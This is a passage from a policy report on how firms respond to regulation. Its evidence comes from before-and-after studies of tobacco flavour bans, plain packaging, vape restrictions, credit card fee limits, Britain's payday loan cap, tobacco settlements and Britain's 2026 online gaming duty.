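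Checking ages is harder for Instagram than for a pornographic site. A pornographic site can check everyone on entry, and it does not matter if adults find this annoying. Instagram has to find the children among its existing users, and a strict check would drive away adults who refuse to show identification. The British law allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. The Australian government has doubled its maximum fine since the law took effect, to A$109.2 million (about US$76 million), according to *违反未成年社交媒体禁令，澳大利亚将起诉脸书等五大平台* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about US$200 billion, so it would earn that amount in three or four hours, although a court could impose more than one fine.

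A platform also has something to gain from a weak age check, because children who stay now may become adult users later. A "reasonable steps" standard lets the company decide how hard to try, and it is a poor judge of that when it profits from failure. Betting shops had no such leeway in 2019, because an inspector could see whether a terminal obeyed the £2 limit.

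## Before-and-after studies of product rules: tobacco and consumer credit

Rules on tobacco and credit are easier to enforce than an age limit on social media because inspectors can buy a packet of cigarettes or read a loan contract. Companies have mostly obeyed these rules, so the rules are better tests of substitution than Belgium's loot box ban, which most companies ignored.

### The American ban on flavoured cigarettes

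Since September 2009, US law has banned cigarettes that taste of anything except tobacco or menthol. The banned flavours, such as fruit, sweets and cloves, had made up only around 1% of the market, while more than a quarter of American smokers used menthol.

Charles Courtemanche and colleagues studied the ban using a national survey of school pupils from 1999 to 2013. *The actual and anticipated effects of a menthol cigarette ban*, a review of research on flavour bans, reports that in the four years after the ban, the share of young people who had smoked a cigarette in the past 30 days fell by 17%, while use of cigars, pipes and smokeless tobacco rose by 14%. The chance that a young person used any tobacco product fell by 6%. The study also found a sharp rise in menthol smoking.

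The direction of these changes is more convincing than their size. The ban was nationwide, so there was no similar group without it for comparison, and the federal cigarette tax rose from 39 cents to $1.01 a packet in the same year. A 17% fall in smoking also seems large for a ban on products that few people bought, even if young people bought them more than adults did.

Companies also moved to the nearest legal product. The importer of Djarum clove cigarettes began selling clove cigars of about the same size, which the ban on flavoured cigarettes did not cover.

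Canada banned flavoured cigarillos in 2010, under a law that also covered flavoured cigarettes other than menthol. According to the same review, Nguyen and colleagues found that cigarillo use among people aged 15 to 24 fell by 22%, with no evidence that more of them smoked cigarettes. But among cigars, the law covered only small ones, defined partly by weight, and companies soon sold flavoured cigars just above the 1.4-gram limit.

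### Menthol bans in Canada and Europe

Nova Scotia banned menthol cigarettes in 2015, and by late 2017 such bans covered all of Canada. *Analysis of Wholesale Cigarette Sales in Canada After Menthol Cigarette Bans* reports that legal menthol sales fell to zero in every province and that total cigarette sales fell by 4.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0% to 8.2%.

Surveys suggest that the true effect was near the bottom of that range. In a before-and-after comparison, *Smoking prevalence and purchasing of menthol cigarettes since the menthol flavour ban* found that 59% of menthol smokers switched to ordinary cigarettes, 22% quit and 20% said they still smoked menthols. Menthols had only about 5% of the Canadian market, so the ban alone could hardly have cut total sales by 4.6% when most menthol smokers kept smoking. Something else, such as higher taxes or more buying outside legal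 shops, probably contributed.

Some of the menthol smokers who quit would have done so without the ban, so it is fairer to compare menthol smokers' quit rate with that of other smokers. *Tobacco use behaviors in response to menthol restriction* found that 21.5% of menthol smokers had quit two years after the ban, compared with 14.0% of other smokers. If the two groups would otherwise have quit at the same rate, the ban led about 7 or 8 of every 100 menthol smokers to quit.

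The European Union's menthol ban took effect in May 2020, and Britain adopted it too. *Impact of the European Union's menthol cigarette ban on smoking cessation outcomes* tracked Dutch smokers before and after the ban. About a year later, 26.1% of the menthol smokers had quit, compared with 14.1% of the others. The gap is wider than in Canada, but the study included only 99 menthol smokers, and the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for other differences. Another 40% of the menthol smokers had switched to ordinary cigarettes, and 33% said they still smoked menthols.

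Two other European studies are harder to interpret. *Support for a ban on characterizing flavours in cigarettes in the UK* cites a survey in which fewer English 16- to 19-year-olds smoked menthol or capsule cigarettes in August 2020 than in February, but the pandemic disrupted their lives in between. Poland fought the ban at the European Court of Justice and lost, and a later study of its cigarette sales, *An analysis of cigarette sales during Poland's menthol cigarette sales ban*, is subtitled "small effects with large policy implications".

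The Dutch figure of 33% is well above the Canadian 20%, and the wording of the two laws may explain part of the gap. Canada banned menthol as an ingredient. The EU banned it as a "characterising flavour", so a company may still add menthol if it does not give the cigarette a noticeable taste. Tests of the packets Canadian smokers were using showed that only 11% were actually smoking menthols, since some people had apparently mistaken a replacement brand for their old one. Companies had encouraged this confusion by selling the replacements in green packets.

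European companies had more legal options. Shops sold menthol-flavoured cards to put inside a packet and capsules to push into a filter. The ban did not cover cigarillos, and in 2020 Japan Tobacco launched one in Britain that had a peppermint capsule and came in packs of ten. Heated tobacco could also contain menthol until a 2022 EU directive ended that exemption.

### Plain packets in Australia

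In December 2012 Australia became the first country to require plain tobacco packaging. Every packet has the same drab brown colour, with the brand name in a standard typeface. The law enlarged the picture warnings at the same time.

The government's own review, published in 2016, estimated that an average of 17.2% of people aged 14 and over smoked during the next 34 months, compared with the 17.8% expected from earlier trends and tax rises. By that estimate, the packaging changes explained about a quarter of the fall in smoking. The review did not use a comparable country without the rule, so its result depends on how well the model accounted for taxes. It also could not separate the effect of plain packets from that of the larger warnings. Researchers paid by Philip Morris found no effect among 14- to 17-year-olds, but so few teenagers smoked that the researchers could easily have missed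 a change of half a percentage point.

The rule covered every brand, so smokers could not switch to a branded packet. Companies competed on what the rule left open, with cheaper brands, longer and more colourful names, and packets containing a few extra cigarettes. Australia closed several of these gaps only in 2025, when it standardised the number of cigarettes in a packet, restricted names and banned menthol.

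### Flavoured vapes and the return to cigarettes

Several American states restricted flavoured e-cigarettes in 2019 and 2020 after a surge in vaping among teenagers. Most still let shops sell tobacco-flavoured ones. *Evaluation of Statewide Restrictions on Flavored e-Cigarette Sales in the US* compares sales in these states with sales in states without restrictions. Total e-cigarette sales fell, but sales of tobacco-flavoured e-cigarettes rose by an amount equal to 41% of the decline in Washington, 43% in New York and 49% in Rhode Island. Massachusetts, which temporarily banned all e-cigarettes, had no such rise.

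Massachusetts later banned flavours in every tobacco product, including menthol cigarettes, while New Jersey restricted only flavoured vapes. According to *The impact of two state-level approaches to restricting the sale of flavored tobacco products*, sales of menthol cigarettes and flavoured cigars both fell by more than 95% in Massachusetts, while sales of flavoured cigars rose by about 381% in New Jersey. That rise probably started from a small base, and vapers switching to cigars are unlikely to explain all of it.

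The most serious risk is that vape buyers switch to cigarettes, which are much more harmful. *The actual and anticipated effects of restrictions on flavoured electronic nicotine delivery systems*, a review, covers five American studies of sales. After the restrictions, cigarette sales rose in two studies, stayed flat in one and fell in one, and the fifth did not report them. The fall was in San Francisco, which restricted all flavoured tobacco. Cigarette sales there fell by 23%, compared with 22% in San Diego and 13% in San Jose, which had no such rule, so San Francisco's buyers do not seem to have switched to cigarettes.

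In 2021, Abigail Friedman reached a different conclusion about San Francisco. In surveys, smoking among high school students there rose relative to other districts after the ban. Critics replied that the city's students had answered the survey in late 2018, before inspectors began to enforce the ban, so the rise may have had another cause.

A 2024 paper in *JAMA Health Forum* by Friedman, Michael Pesko and Tyler Whitacre provides better evidence by comparing young adults across states. Where states restricted flavours, daily vaping among people aged 18 to 29 fell by 3.6 percentage points relative to other states, and daily smoking rose by 2.2 points. The restrictions therefore harmed this age group if daily smoking is more than about 1.6 times as harmful as daily vaping, and most health researchers think the ratio is far higher. They may have increased total harm to young adults, as banning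 the less harmful feature did in the invented example of an app with two addictive features. They could still have helped teenagers who would never have smoked.

### Nicotine limits and Britain's generational ban

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) formally proposed limiting nicotine to 0.7 milligrams per gram of tobacco. That is well below the level at which smokers in the trials began to smoke less. The limit would cover cigarettes, rolling and pipe tobacco and most cigars, which would remove the substitutes that weakened the 2009 flavour ban. Vapes and nicotine pouches would be exempt, so smokers who wanted nicotine could still get it without smoke.

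The nicotine limit is still a proposal. The public could comment on it until September 2025, and companies would have two years to comply after a final rule, so it could not take effect before late 2027. Meanwhile, the FDA has loosened its controls on new vapes and pouches, which may put hundreds more products on sale, according to *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up* (Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice, 2026). These products could make a nicotine limit easier for smokers to live with by giving them more alternatives to cigarettes. Without the limit, companies can sell the new products alongside full-strength cigarettes.

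A 2022 New Zealand law would have cut nicotine to very low levels, closed most tobacco shops and stopped sales to anyone born after 2008. A new government repealed it in early 2024, before these measures took effect, and the finance minister said the tobacco revenue would help pay for tax cuts.

Britain has now passed its own generational ban in the Tobacco and Vapes Act, which received Royal Assent in April 2026 (Partridge 2026, *Tobacco & Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent*). From 1 January 2027, shops may not sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, whatever their age, and adults may not buy it for them. The ban also covers herbal smoking products and cigarette papers, according to the NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco*. The Department of Health and Social Care has already issued instructions for retailers in *Selling tobacco, herbal smoking products and cigarette papers*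 (2026).

The ban will have almost no effect on its first day, because the oldest people it covers turn 18 that day and could not legally buy cigarettes before. The minimum age for buying cigarettes will then rise by one year every year. Researchers will have an unusually good comparison between people born in December 2008, who can buy cigarettes for life, and people born in January 2009, who never can. But friends born a few weeks apart may share cigarettes, which would make the ban look weaker in its early years than it will be later.

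### Fees on American credit cards

Opponents of consumer protection rules often argue that a bank that loses one fee will raise another. The Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure (CARD) Act of 2009 provided a good test of that claim because it covered consumer credit cards but not small-business cards, which are nearly the same product. For both, banks check the borrower's personal credit score and the borrower is personally liable for the debt.

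From February 2010, a bank could charge a fee for going over the credit limit only if the customer had agreed in advance to allow such purchases. From August, the fee could not exceed the amount over the limit. Late fees could not exceed $25 in most cases, or $35 for a repeat within six months, and could never exceed the minimum payment due. The Act also banned fees for not using a card and restricted interest rate increases on money already borrowed.

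Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, examined 160 million credit card accounts at the eight largest American banks between 2008 and 2011. They compared changes in consumer cards with changes in small-business cards; the two had moved together before the CARD Act. Before the limits, customers with the lowest credit scores (below 620) paid more in fees (23.3% of their average balance each year) than in interest (20.6%).

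The Act reduced fees by 5.3% of the average balance a year for customers with scores below 660, or about $58 per account. Customers with higher scores saved about $8. Across all accounts the saving was 1.6% of balances, or $11.9 billion a year on the $744 billion that Americans then owed on their cards.

Agarwal and colleagues checked each way the banks could have recovered the money elsewhere. Interest charges for customers with low credit scores did not rise relative to those on small-business cards, either before or after the limits took effect. On new accounts, where banks could set rates freely, interest charges did not rise by nearly enough to make up the loss. The percentage that banks collected from shops on each purchase stayed at about 2%, and spending on rewards and marketing hardly changed. The banks' total income from low-score accounts therefore fell by 6.5% of balances, roughly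 in line with the lost fees.

Credit limits and average balances showed no drop either. The best estimate is that banks recovered none of the lost fees, but the statistics rule out only a recovery of more than 61%.

The same Act included a disclosure rule that required monthly statements to show how much a customer would need to pay to clear the debt in three years. The share of customers paying that amount rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that this saved borrowers at most $57 million a year, about 0.5% of what the fee limits saved.

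### Did some borrowers lose out?

The American Bankers Association's ABA Banking Journal (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same comparison, stating that the pricing and availability of consumer cards shifted markedly after the Act relative to small-business cards. But it is arguing against a different kind of rule, a cap on credit card interest rates. Capping the main price leaves a bank with fewer ways to serve risky customers profitably than limiting late fees does.

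Some academic work supports part of the bankers' case. Nelson (2025), in *Private Information and Price Regulation in the US Credit Card Market*, studied the Act's limits on raising interest rates together with its limits on fees. Before the Act, banks made discretionary rate increases on about half of the accounts with debt each year. They could offer a low rate at first and raise it for customers who turned out to be risky or unlikely to leave. Afterwards they had to set rates with the risk of all their customers in mind, so the safest customers paid more and the riskiest paid less.

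Nelson estimates that the new prices exceeded what over 30% of the safest subprime borrowers (subprime meaning scores below 660) were willing to pay. Nelson also cites a study by Han, Keys and Li, which found that the Act reduced the supply of subprime cards. Even so, average prices fell, and consumers as a group gained at every level of credit score. These gains depended on banks' high margins before the Act, which gave them room to absorb the loss.

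Nelson's results are compatible with those of Agarwal and colleagues. The latter study measured averages, which can fall while some people pay more, and its estimate of the number of new accounts was too imprecise to show whether banks were turning people away. The Act's benefits went mostly to people who already had cards, while some people looking for a first card did worse.

The Act may also have weakened competition. *Does Price Regulation Affect Competition?* (Dou, Li and Ronen, 2019) examined the interest rates in banks' offers, again using small-business cards for comparison. After the Act, banks responded less to changes in their rivals' rates, especially cuts. A bank that cannot easily raise a rate later has reason to be careful about lowering it, and a Cato Institute brief on the study describes the same constraint.

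When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau tried to cut most late fees to $8 in 2024, critics again predicted higher interest rates and less credit. One of the researchers behind the 160-million-account study answered them in American Banker. A court blocked the rule before it took effect and struck it down in 2025, so the critics' prediction was never tested.

The study's data also end two years after the Act, so they cannot show what banks did later. The Bureau reported in 2024 that the gap between credit card rates and banks' benchmark lending rate had grown from 9.6 percentage points in 2013 to 14.3 in 2023. The increase began years after the Act, and nobody has shown that the Act caused it, but the study cannot rule out that banks slowly recovered the lost fees through higher rates.

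### Britain's cap on the cost of payday loans

The British cap limits the whole cost of a payday loan, both per day and in total. A lender has no unregulated fee to raise, so it can only lend to fewer people or change the length of its loans.

The FCA's *High-cost credit* (2017) found that a typical loan cost borrowers over £100 before the cap and about £60 after it, a saving of around £150 million a year for 760,000 borrowers. The share of lenders' revenue that came from late payments and defaults fell from about half to between 20% and 25%.

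Lending also shrank. In 2013, 1.7 million people took out 10.3 million loans worth £2.5 billion. In 2016, 760,000 people took out 3.6 million loans worth a little over £1 billion. Most of the fall came in 2014, before the cap, when the FCA took over regulation, restricted debt rollovers and made lenders check that borrowers could afford to repay. Applications fell by more than lenders' stricter standards could explain, perhaps because lenders had cut their advertising. The FCA did not try to separate the effect of the cap from those of the other changes.

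Comparing the first half of 2015 with the previous six months allows a rough separation. The amount lent fell by about a quarter and revenue by about half, so revenue per pound lent fell by roughly a third. The cap is the most likely reason for that fall.

Lenders responded by offering longer loans, repaid in instalments. At the maximum rate of 0.8% a day, a £200 loan costs £48 over 30 days, and the charges do not reach the £200 limit until day 125, so a longer loan can still earn a lender a lot. Borrowers missed single payments more often, but fewer of them defaulted. After the cap, as before it, people who took out a first payday loan were more likely to get into trouble with other debts in the following months than their credit history predicted.

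People who were refused a loan generally did not find a similar one elsewhere. In the FCA's survey, 60% did not borrow at all, about 25% turned to friends, family or other informal sources, and 15% took out another form of commercial credit. Asked later, 63% thought the refusal had been for the best.

The FCA found no strong evidence that the cap had driven people to illegal lenders, but its data were limited. Of the refused applicants who borrowed informally, 3% said the lender lent to earn money, which is probably only a few people in a survey of 1,800. People who owe money to a loan shark are also hard to find and reluctant to talk. In 2022 the Centre for Social Justice, a think tank, estimated that more than a million people in England were borrowing from illegal lenders, far more than older estimates. By then several large legal lenders had closed, including Wonga in 2018 after many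 compensation claims, so the cap may be only one of several causes of any increase.

The cap remains at its original level. According to the FCA's *High-cost short-term credit*, lenders and consumer groups broadly supported keeping it, and in September 2026 the FCA dropped the second stage of its latest review, which would have analysed new data.

### Why substitution varied so much

| Rule | Closest legal alternative | How much came back |
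|---|---|---|
| US flavoured cigarette ban, 2009 | Menthol cigarettes, flavoured cigars | Youth cigarette use −17%, other tobacco +14%, any tobacco −6% |
| Canadian menthol ban | Ordinary cigarettes | 59% of menthol smokers switched |
| US state limits on flavoured vapes | Tobacco-flavoured vapes, cigarettes | Tobacco-flavoured vapes regained 41–49% of the decline |
| US credit card fee limits | Higher interest or other fees | Best estimate none, at most 61% |
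| British payday loan cap | Other commercial credit | 15% of refused applicants took it |

Substitution was largest where a close alternative remained available. Menthol smokers could buy ordinary cigarettes at the same counter for about the same price. Payday borrowers wanted fast cash without many questions, and few other legal lenders offered that. How harmful the alternative is matters as much as how similar it is. A ban achieves little if menthol smokers switch to ordinary cigarettes, whereas vapers who switch to cigarettes end up worse off than before.

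A rule's effect also depends on whether buyers notice the term it restricts, which explains why the credit card limits worked so well. Suppose a card charges 18% interest, and its customers also pay fees worth 5% of their balance that they didn't consider when choosing it. If a rule abolishes the fees, the bank could raise the rate to 23% to recover the money, but the card would look more expensive and some customers would leave. If customers had considered the fees from the start, the card would already have seemed to cost 23%, and the bank could move the whole 5% into the interest rate without making the card look more expensive.

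Agarwal and colleagues show that banks recover all the revenue they lose to limits on fees if customers notice every fee or if competition has already pushed prices down to cost. They recover less when fees go unnoticed and margins are high. Where margins are low, a rule against hidden fees will mostly move costs from people who pay the fees to people who do not. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study which found that banks recovered about 30% of the revenue they lost under the Durbin Amendment, which capped what large American banks could charge shops for debit card payments.

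Smokers often choose a product for its flavour, so they notice at once when it is removed and look for a replacement, which gives companies a reason to supply one. Autoplay is more like the credit card fees. Few people choose a video app because the next clip starts by itself, so a company that lost autoplay could not count on customers looking for it elsewhere. It could still replace autoplay with another feature that users do not notice. Bar-Gill and Bubb's *Credit Card Pricing* predicted that banks would respond to the CARD Act in a similar way, by raising unnoticed charges that the Act left unregulated. Income from those charges did not rise, which is the strongest evidence in this field against the claim that firms always find another harmful feature.

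The CARD Act also left fewer loopholes than most of the tobacco rules. It required all penalty fees to be "reasonable and proportional", so a bank could not avoid the limit by charging a penalty under a new name. The 2009 flavour ban covered cigarettes but not cigars, and the EU's menthol ban exempted cigarillos and, at first, heated tobacco. In each case companies sold the flavour in products the law did not cover. Even when a rule covers every product, buyers can cross a border. Massachusetts banned flavours in all tobacco products, but a smoker could drive to New Hampshire for menthols and would be counted in Massachusetts sales data as having stopped buying them.

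## Before-and-after studies of taxes, commissions and pay rules

When governments banned a flavour, smokers and companies often moved to the nearest legal product. A tax, a settlement or a commission ban leaves every product on sale, so companies look for other ways to protect their income. They may pass the cost on to customers, pay staff the same money under another name, or earn more from something the rule does not cover. If they can do none of these, they gain less from the harm and may cause less of it. Most studies measure only prices or pay, not whether the harm fell.

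### Taxes on cigarettes

In rich countries, a 10% rise in cigarette prices typically cuts consumption by about 4%, according to a 2011 review by the International Agency for Research on Cancer. About half of that fall comes from people who quit or never start, and the rest from smokers who cut down. In France, the inflation-adjusted price tripled between 1990 and 2005, and consumption per adult halved (Prabhat Jha and Richard Peto, 2014).

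Young people also used to respond strongly to cigarette taxes. Christopher Carpenter and Philip Cook (2008) compared American states that raised taxes at different times and found that an extra dollar a packet cut youth smoking by 3 to 6 percentage points. Benjamin Hansen, Joseph Sabia and Daniel Rees (2017) added data up to 2013 and found that the effect had largely disappeared in the later years. The teenagers who still smoked by then may have been those who cared least about the price.

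A tax costs the company much less than it costs the smoker. Suppose a packet sells for £15, of which the company receives £3. If the government adds £1.50 of tax, sales fall by about 4%. The company can recover the lost revenue by raising its own share by 13p, which adds less than 1% to the retail price and reduces sales only slightly further. After decades of tax rises in Britain, Robert Branston and Anna Gilmore (2015) estimated that tobacco companies still made at least £1 billion a year there, with profit margins of up to 68%.

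Companies also choose which smokers pay for a tax rise. Gilmore and colleagues examined British sales from 2001 to 2009 in the pricing study that described overshifting. Companies raised the prices of their more expensive brands by more than the tax. They absorbed part of the tax on the cheapest brands, so the price after inflation hardly changed between 2006 and 2009, and those brands doubled their market share. Smokers who might have quit over the price could buy a cheaper brand instead. Many also switched to hand-rolled tobacco, which was taxed less per cigarette. The share of British male smokers who mainly rolled their own rose from 18% in 1990 to 40% in 2011.

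In 2017 Britain introduced a minimum excise tax, which sets a floor on the tax for each packet of cigarettes, however cheap the brand. This makes deep discounts more expensive for companies, but they can still raise the prices of other brands instead.

### The American and Canadian settlements

In November 1998 the four largest American cigarette companies settled lawsuits by 46 states over the cost of treating smokers. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years and to stop using billboards and cartoon characters in their advertising. The payments depend on how many cigarettes the companies sell each year. In *The Tobacco Deal* (1998), Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer had criticised an earlier version because such payments are in effect a tax on future smokers, whatever the companies did in the past.

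The companies raised their prices by 45 cents a packet as soon as they signed. Including their separate deals with the other four states, they owed an average of about $10 billion a year. Americans were buying about 23 billion packets a year at the time, so the price rise covered the full cost of about 42 cents a packet. Cigarette consumption fell by about 6% in 1999.

Frank Sloan and colleagues (2004) concluded that the 1998 tobacco settlement did not seriously harm the companies and that some of its terms may have increased their profits. One term encouraged states to pass laws requiring companies outside the settlement to set aside sums similar to the settlement payments, which limited how far new rivals could undercut the four largest companies. Although the settlement banned their billboards, the companies also increased their marketing spending from $6.7 billion in 1998 to $15.1 billion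 in 2003. Most of the 2003 money paid for discounts, which partly offset the price rise that followed the settlement.

Matthew Farrelly and colleagues (2005) estimated that "truth", an advertising campaign funded by the settlement, accounted for about 22% of the fall in youth smoking between 1999 and 2002. But the settlement also gave state governments a financial interest in cigarette sales. In 2003 an Illinois judge required Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a judgment, and the company warned that it might miss its settlement payments. A group of state attorneys general then asked for a smaller bond.

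Under Canada's settlement, which a court approved in March 2025, three tobacco companies will pay C$32.5 billion. About C$12.5 billion comes first, from the cash they held. They will pay the rest out of profits, at first handing over 85% of what they earn after tax. Unlike a charge per packet, a charge on profit gives a company no reason to raise its price.

The Canadian formula changes what the companies would prefer to sell. It leaves out profits from newer products such as vapes and nicotine pouches, according to British American Tobacco, which owns one of the three companies. The company keeps 15 cents of an extra dollar of cigarette profit and all of an extra dollar of profit from pouches. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the other 85 cents pay off a fixed debt that the company would otherwise pay later. Provinces and territories will receive most of the money, and sooner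 if Canadians keep smoking. The companies also remain in private hands, which Callard and colleagues had argued against 20 years earlier. It is too soon to measure any effect on smoking.

### The penalty for missing youth smoking targets

The earlier American deal, from June 1997, included an outcome standard that would have required the companies to cut underage smoking by 30% within five years, 50% within seven and 60% within ten. They would have paid $80 million for each percentage point by which they missed a target, up to $2 billion a year. The negotiators based the $80 million on the profit the industry could expect from the additional young smokers over their lifetimes. The companies could have recovered up to 75% of a penalty by showing that they had taken all reasonable steps.

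The deal needed an act of Congress to take effect. Senator John McCain's bill made the terms tougher and added penalties on individual companies. The companies turned against it and paid for advertisements attacking it, and in June 1998 it fell three votes short of the 60 it needed in the Senate. The November settlement dropped the targets.

By a rough calculation, the original penalty might have cost the companies $1.9 billion for 2007, just below the maximum. About 19% of American final-year school pupils smoked daily in the deal's baseline years, 1986 to 1996. By 2007 the figure had fallen by about 36%, to 12.3%, which was about 24 points short of that year's 60% reduction target. Americans bought about 18 billion packets that year, so a price rise of 11 cents a packet would have covered the penalty. With the full 75% refund, a rise of less than 3 cents would have been enough.

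The penalty also would have given each company a weak incentive, because the whole industry would have shared it. A company with a quarter of the market that lowered the national rate by one point would have saved only $20 million of the $80 million, and lost all the future profit from the young customers it gave up. McCain's penalties on individual companies would have reduced this problem. A penalty well above the expected profit would also have made it harder for companies to treat it as a cost of business.

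### Britain's 40% duty on online gaming

On 1 April 2026 Britain raised its duty on online casino games and slots from 21% to 40%. The duty applies to gross gambling yield, so companies cannot deduct their costs. In *Gambling duty changes* (2025), the UK government said it wanted to discourage companies from steering customers towards more harmful products. The duty on online sports betting is still 15%, but will rise to 25% for most bets in April 2027. Of every £100 customers lose, a company now keeps £60 on slots and £85 on sports bets after duty. Before the April 2026 change it kept £79 on slots, and from April 2027 it will keep £75 on most sports bets.

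The first figures show no fall in online casino losses. Tupikova's *Remote Gaming Duty Receipts Doubled to £590m in July* (2026) reports that the duty raised £590 million that month, 108% more than a year earlier. The higher rate alone would have added 90%, so the taxable amount grew by about 9%. Tupikova's *Gambling Commission: GB GGY £4.7bn in April to June 2026* (2026) gives the Commission's figure for online casino yield that quarter as £1.6 billion, compared with a quarterly average of about £1.4 billion in the previous year. Yield had grown by 14.8% in that previous year, so the duty may have slowed the growth, but a single quarter is not enough to tell.

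Customers can lose more money even if they gamble less, because companies can reduce payouts. A company whose slot game keeps 5% of stakes had 3.95% left after the old duty. To have the same left after the new one, it would have to keep about 6.6%, cutting the payout from 95% to 93.4%. Few players would notice the difference over an evening, so companies could pass on the duty through lower payouts, much as banks once hid costs in credit card fees. In its assessment, the government warned that companies might offer worse odds or payouts. Researchers will find this hard to check, because the Gambling Commission's quarterly figures for spins and losses stop just before the duty rose.

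The duty should reduce spending on promotions. A bonus is profitable only if the customer it attracts later loses enough money. A customer who loses £100 on slots is now worth £60 before other costs, down from £79, so companies can afford to spend less on attracting customers. Evoke, which owns William Hill, told investors before the change that it hoped to recover about half the cost, partly by cutting marketing and promotions. Goldsmith (2026), in *How has the UK operator landscape changed since the RGD hike*, describes job cuts and betting shop closures, and expects the largest companies to gain market share. Companies are also renegotiating with their game suppliers, according to iGB's *How the UK's gambling tax hike is hurting B2B suppliers* (2026).

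Free bets have already caused a dispute over what counts as taxable. Companies pay duty on the face value of a free play the first time a customer uses it, according to the Office for Budget Responsibility's *Betting and gaming duties* (2025). The tax authority lost a tribunal case involving Jumpman Gaming and now plans to rewrite its rules on free plays, prizes and tournaments from April 2027, according to *HMRC Plans New Freeplay Tax Rules After Jumpman Tribunal Defeat* (2026). The higher duty rate gives companies more reason to pursue such disputes, because keeping £1 million out of the taxable total now saves them £400,000, compared with £210,000 before.

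A separate levy on gambling companies began in April 2025 to pay for research, prevention and treatment. It raises about £100 million a year, and Parliament set the rates in law. In Parallel Parliament's *Gambling Levy Regulations 2025 Debate* (2025), the minister warned that companies could lose their licences if they did not pay. Most online operators owe 1.1% of their yield. If a customer loses £100 and the company keeps £60 after duty, the levy takes about £1 of that, which is too little to change how the company designs or sells its games. The levy may still reduce harm through the treatment it pays for.

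### Have gamblers moved to illegal sites?

Before the duty rose, H2 Gambling Capital (2025), a consultancy that serves the industry, forecast that the changes to gambling duties would raise about £800 million a year, compared with £1.6 billion if nobody changed their behaviour. H2 expected companies to cut bonuses and some customers to move to illegal sites, leaving licensed companies with 84% of the market. Evans (2026) reports in *H2 report finds offshore online market growth linked to tax hike* that H2 linked the duty to offshore growth again in July. Both are projections, and the July tax receipts do not yet show a large shift.

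Illegal gambling was growing long before the duty rose, so a further increase would not show that the duty caused it. Visits to illegal betting sites increased 19-fold from 2021, according to horseracing authorities' figures (Evans, *Illegal betting website traffic surges 19-fold in Britain since 2021 says IFHA*, 2026). Official statistics cannot show the duty's effect either, because the Gambling Commission published its first survey baseline for illegal gambling only in November, seven months after the duty changed (Tupikova, *Gambling Commission Illegal Gambling Index Sets First Baseline*, 2026).

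With account holders' consent, the Commission searched bank records and found 3,426 payments to illegal operators, according to Tupikova's *Gambling Commission Open Banking Study Tracks Illegal Gambling* (2026). *UKGC Study* (2026) reports that among those who paid illegal sites repeatedly, 91% also used licensed ones, and 45% scored 8 or more on the standard index of problem gambling. Illegal sites therefore seem to supplement licensed gambling more often than they replace it. But many of their regular customers are the people whom gambling harms most, so even a small shift to illegal sites could matter. The government has promised the Commission another £26 million over three years to act against the illegal market, according to the UK government's *The Tax Treatment of Remote Gambling*.

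### The customers a flat duty leaves most valuable

The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Gambling Harm—Time for Action* (2026) describes the industry as "particularly reliant" on a small group of big spenders and finds that it makes disproportionate profits from people in deprived areas. Will Prochaska, who campaigns against gambling advertising, told the committee that 5% of customers provide 86% of online profits (House of Lords Liaison Committee, *Social and economic impact of the gambling industry*, 2026). David Forrest and Ian McHale found in data from British online gamblers that the top 5% provided just over two-thirds of revenue (Vixio, *UK Study Affirms Online Gambling Dependence On High-Rollers*).

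The same two researchers and NatCen, the National Centre for Social Research, analysed records from 139,152 online accounts. The fifth of gaming accounts that staked the most produced just over 90% of revenue. People in the most deprived fifth of areas accounted for 25% of gaming losses, compared with 15% for those in the least deprived fifth.

A flat duty does not change this pattern, because it takes the same 40% of every pound lost. It may even make heavy losers more important to companies. Suppose each customer costs a company £5 a year in identity checks and support. When the duty was 21%, a customer who lost £10 a year brought in £2.90 after duty and costs, and one who lost £1,000 brought in £785. At 40%, they bring in £1 and £595. The company used to earn about 270 times as much from the heavier loser, and now earns 595 times as much.

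A duty whose rate rose with each customer's losses would weaken that incentive. A government could, for example, charge 20% on the first £500 a customer loses in a year and 80% on anything beyond it. Carnovale and Ramirez's proposed tax on attention works in a similar way. Losses that a heavy gambler spread over several companies could escape the higher rate unless the tax authority combined the companies' records. The duty would also make illegal sites more attractive to big spenders. Forrest and McHale warned that strict spending limits would pose "an existential threat to regulated operators" if those customers left, and a steep duty could have a similar effect.

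Prochaska argues that heavy losers run out of money or bar themselves from gambling, so companies have to keep advertising to replace them. Industry witnesses told the Liaison Committee that companies advertise mainly to take customers from each other, in a market that has shrunk by 7% after inflation in ten years. Both accounts could be partly true. If Prochaska is right, the new duty should reduce recruitment, because each new customer will be worth less to the companies.

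The Lords committee recommended a ban on gambling advertising and was unconvinced that a ban would push customers towards illegal sites (UK Parliament, *Comprehensive ban on gambling advertising recommended by new Lords report*, 2026). Industry critics replied that the committee had relied on a disputed survey and on interviews with state monopolies (Bjoerck, *Industry challenges the evidence behind the Lords' call*, 2026). The government rejected the ban in November (Tupikova, *UK Government Rejects Lords Call for a Gambling Ad Ban*, 2026).

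The Treasury also has an interest in the industry's revenue. Online gaming duty provided half of all gambling tax receipts between April and July, according to *UK Remote Gaming Duty Now Half Of All Gambling Tax Receipts* (2026).

### Commission on investment advice

Until the end of 2012, companies that sold investments in Britain could pay commission to the advisers who recommended their products. The regulator then banned these payments on new advice and made advisers agree a fee with the client instead. It also required advisers to have better qualifications, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

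Europe Economics, a consultancy that reviewed the reform for the FCA in 2014, found that sales of products that had paid high commission fell and sales of products that had paid little or none rose. This is what one would expect from the Indian insurance audits. The ban covered a wide range of investments, so advisers could not do as the Indian agents had done and switch to another product that still paid commission.

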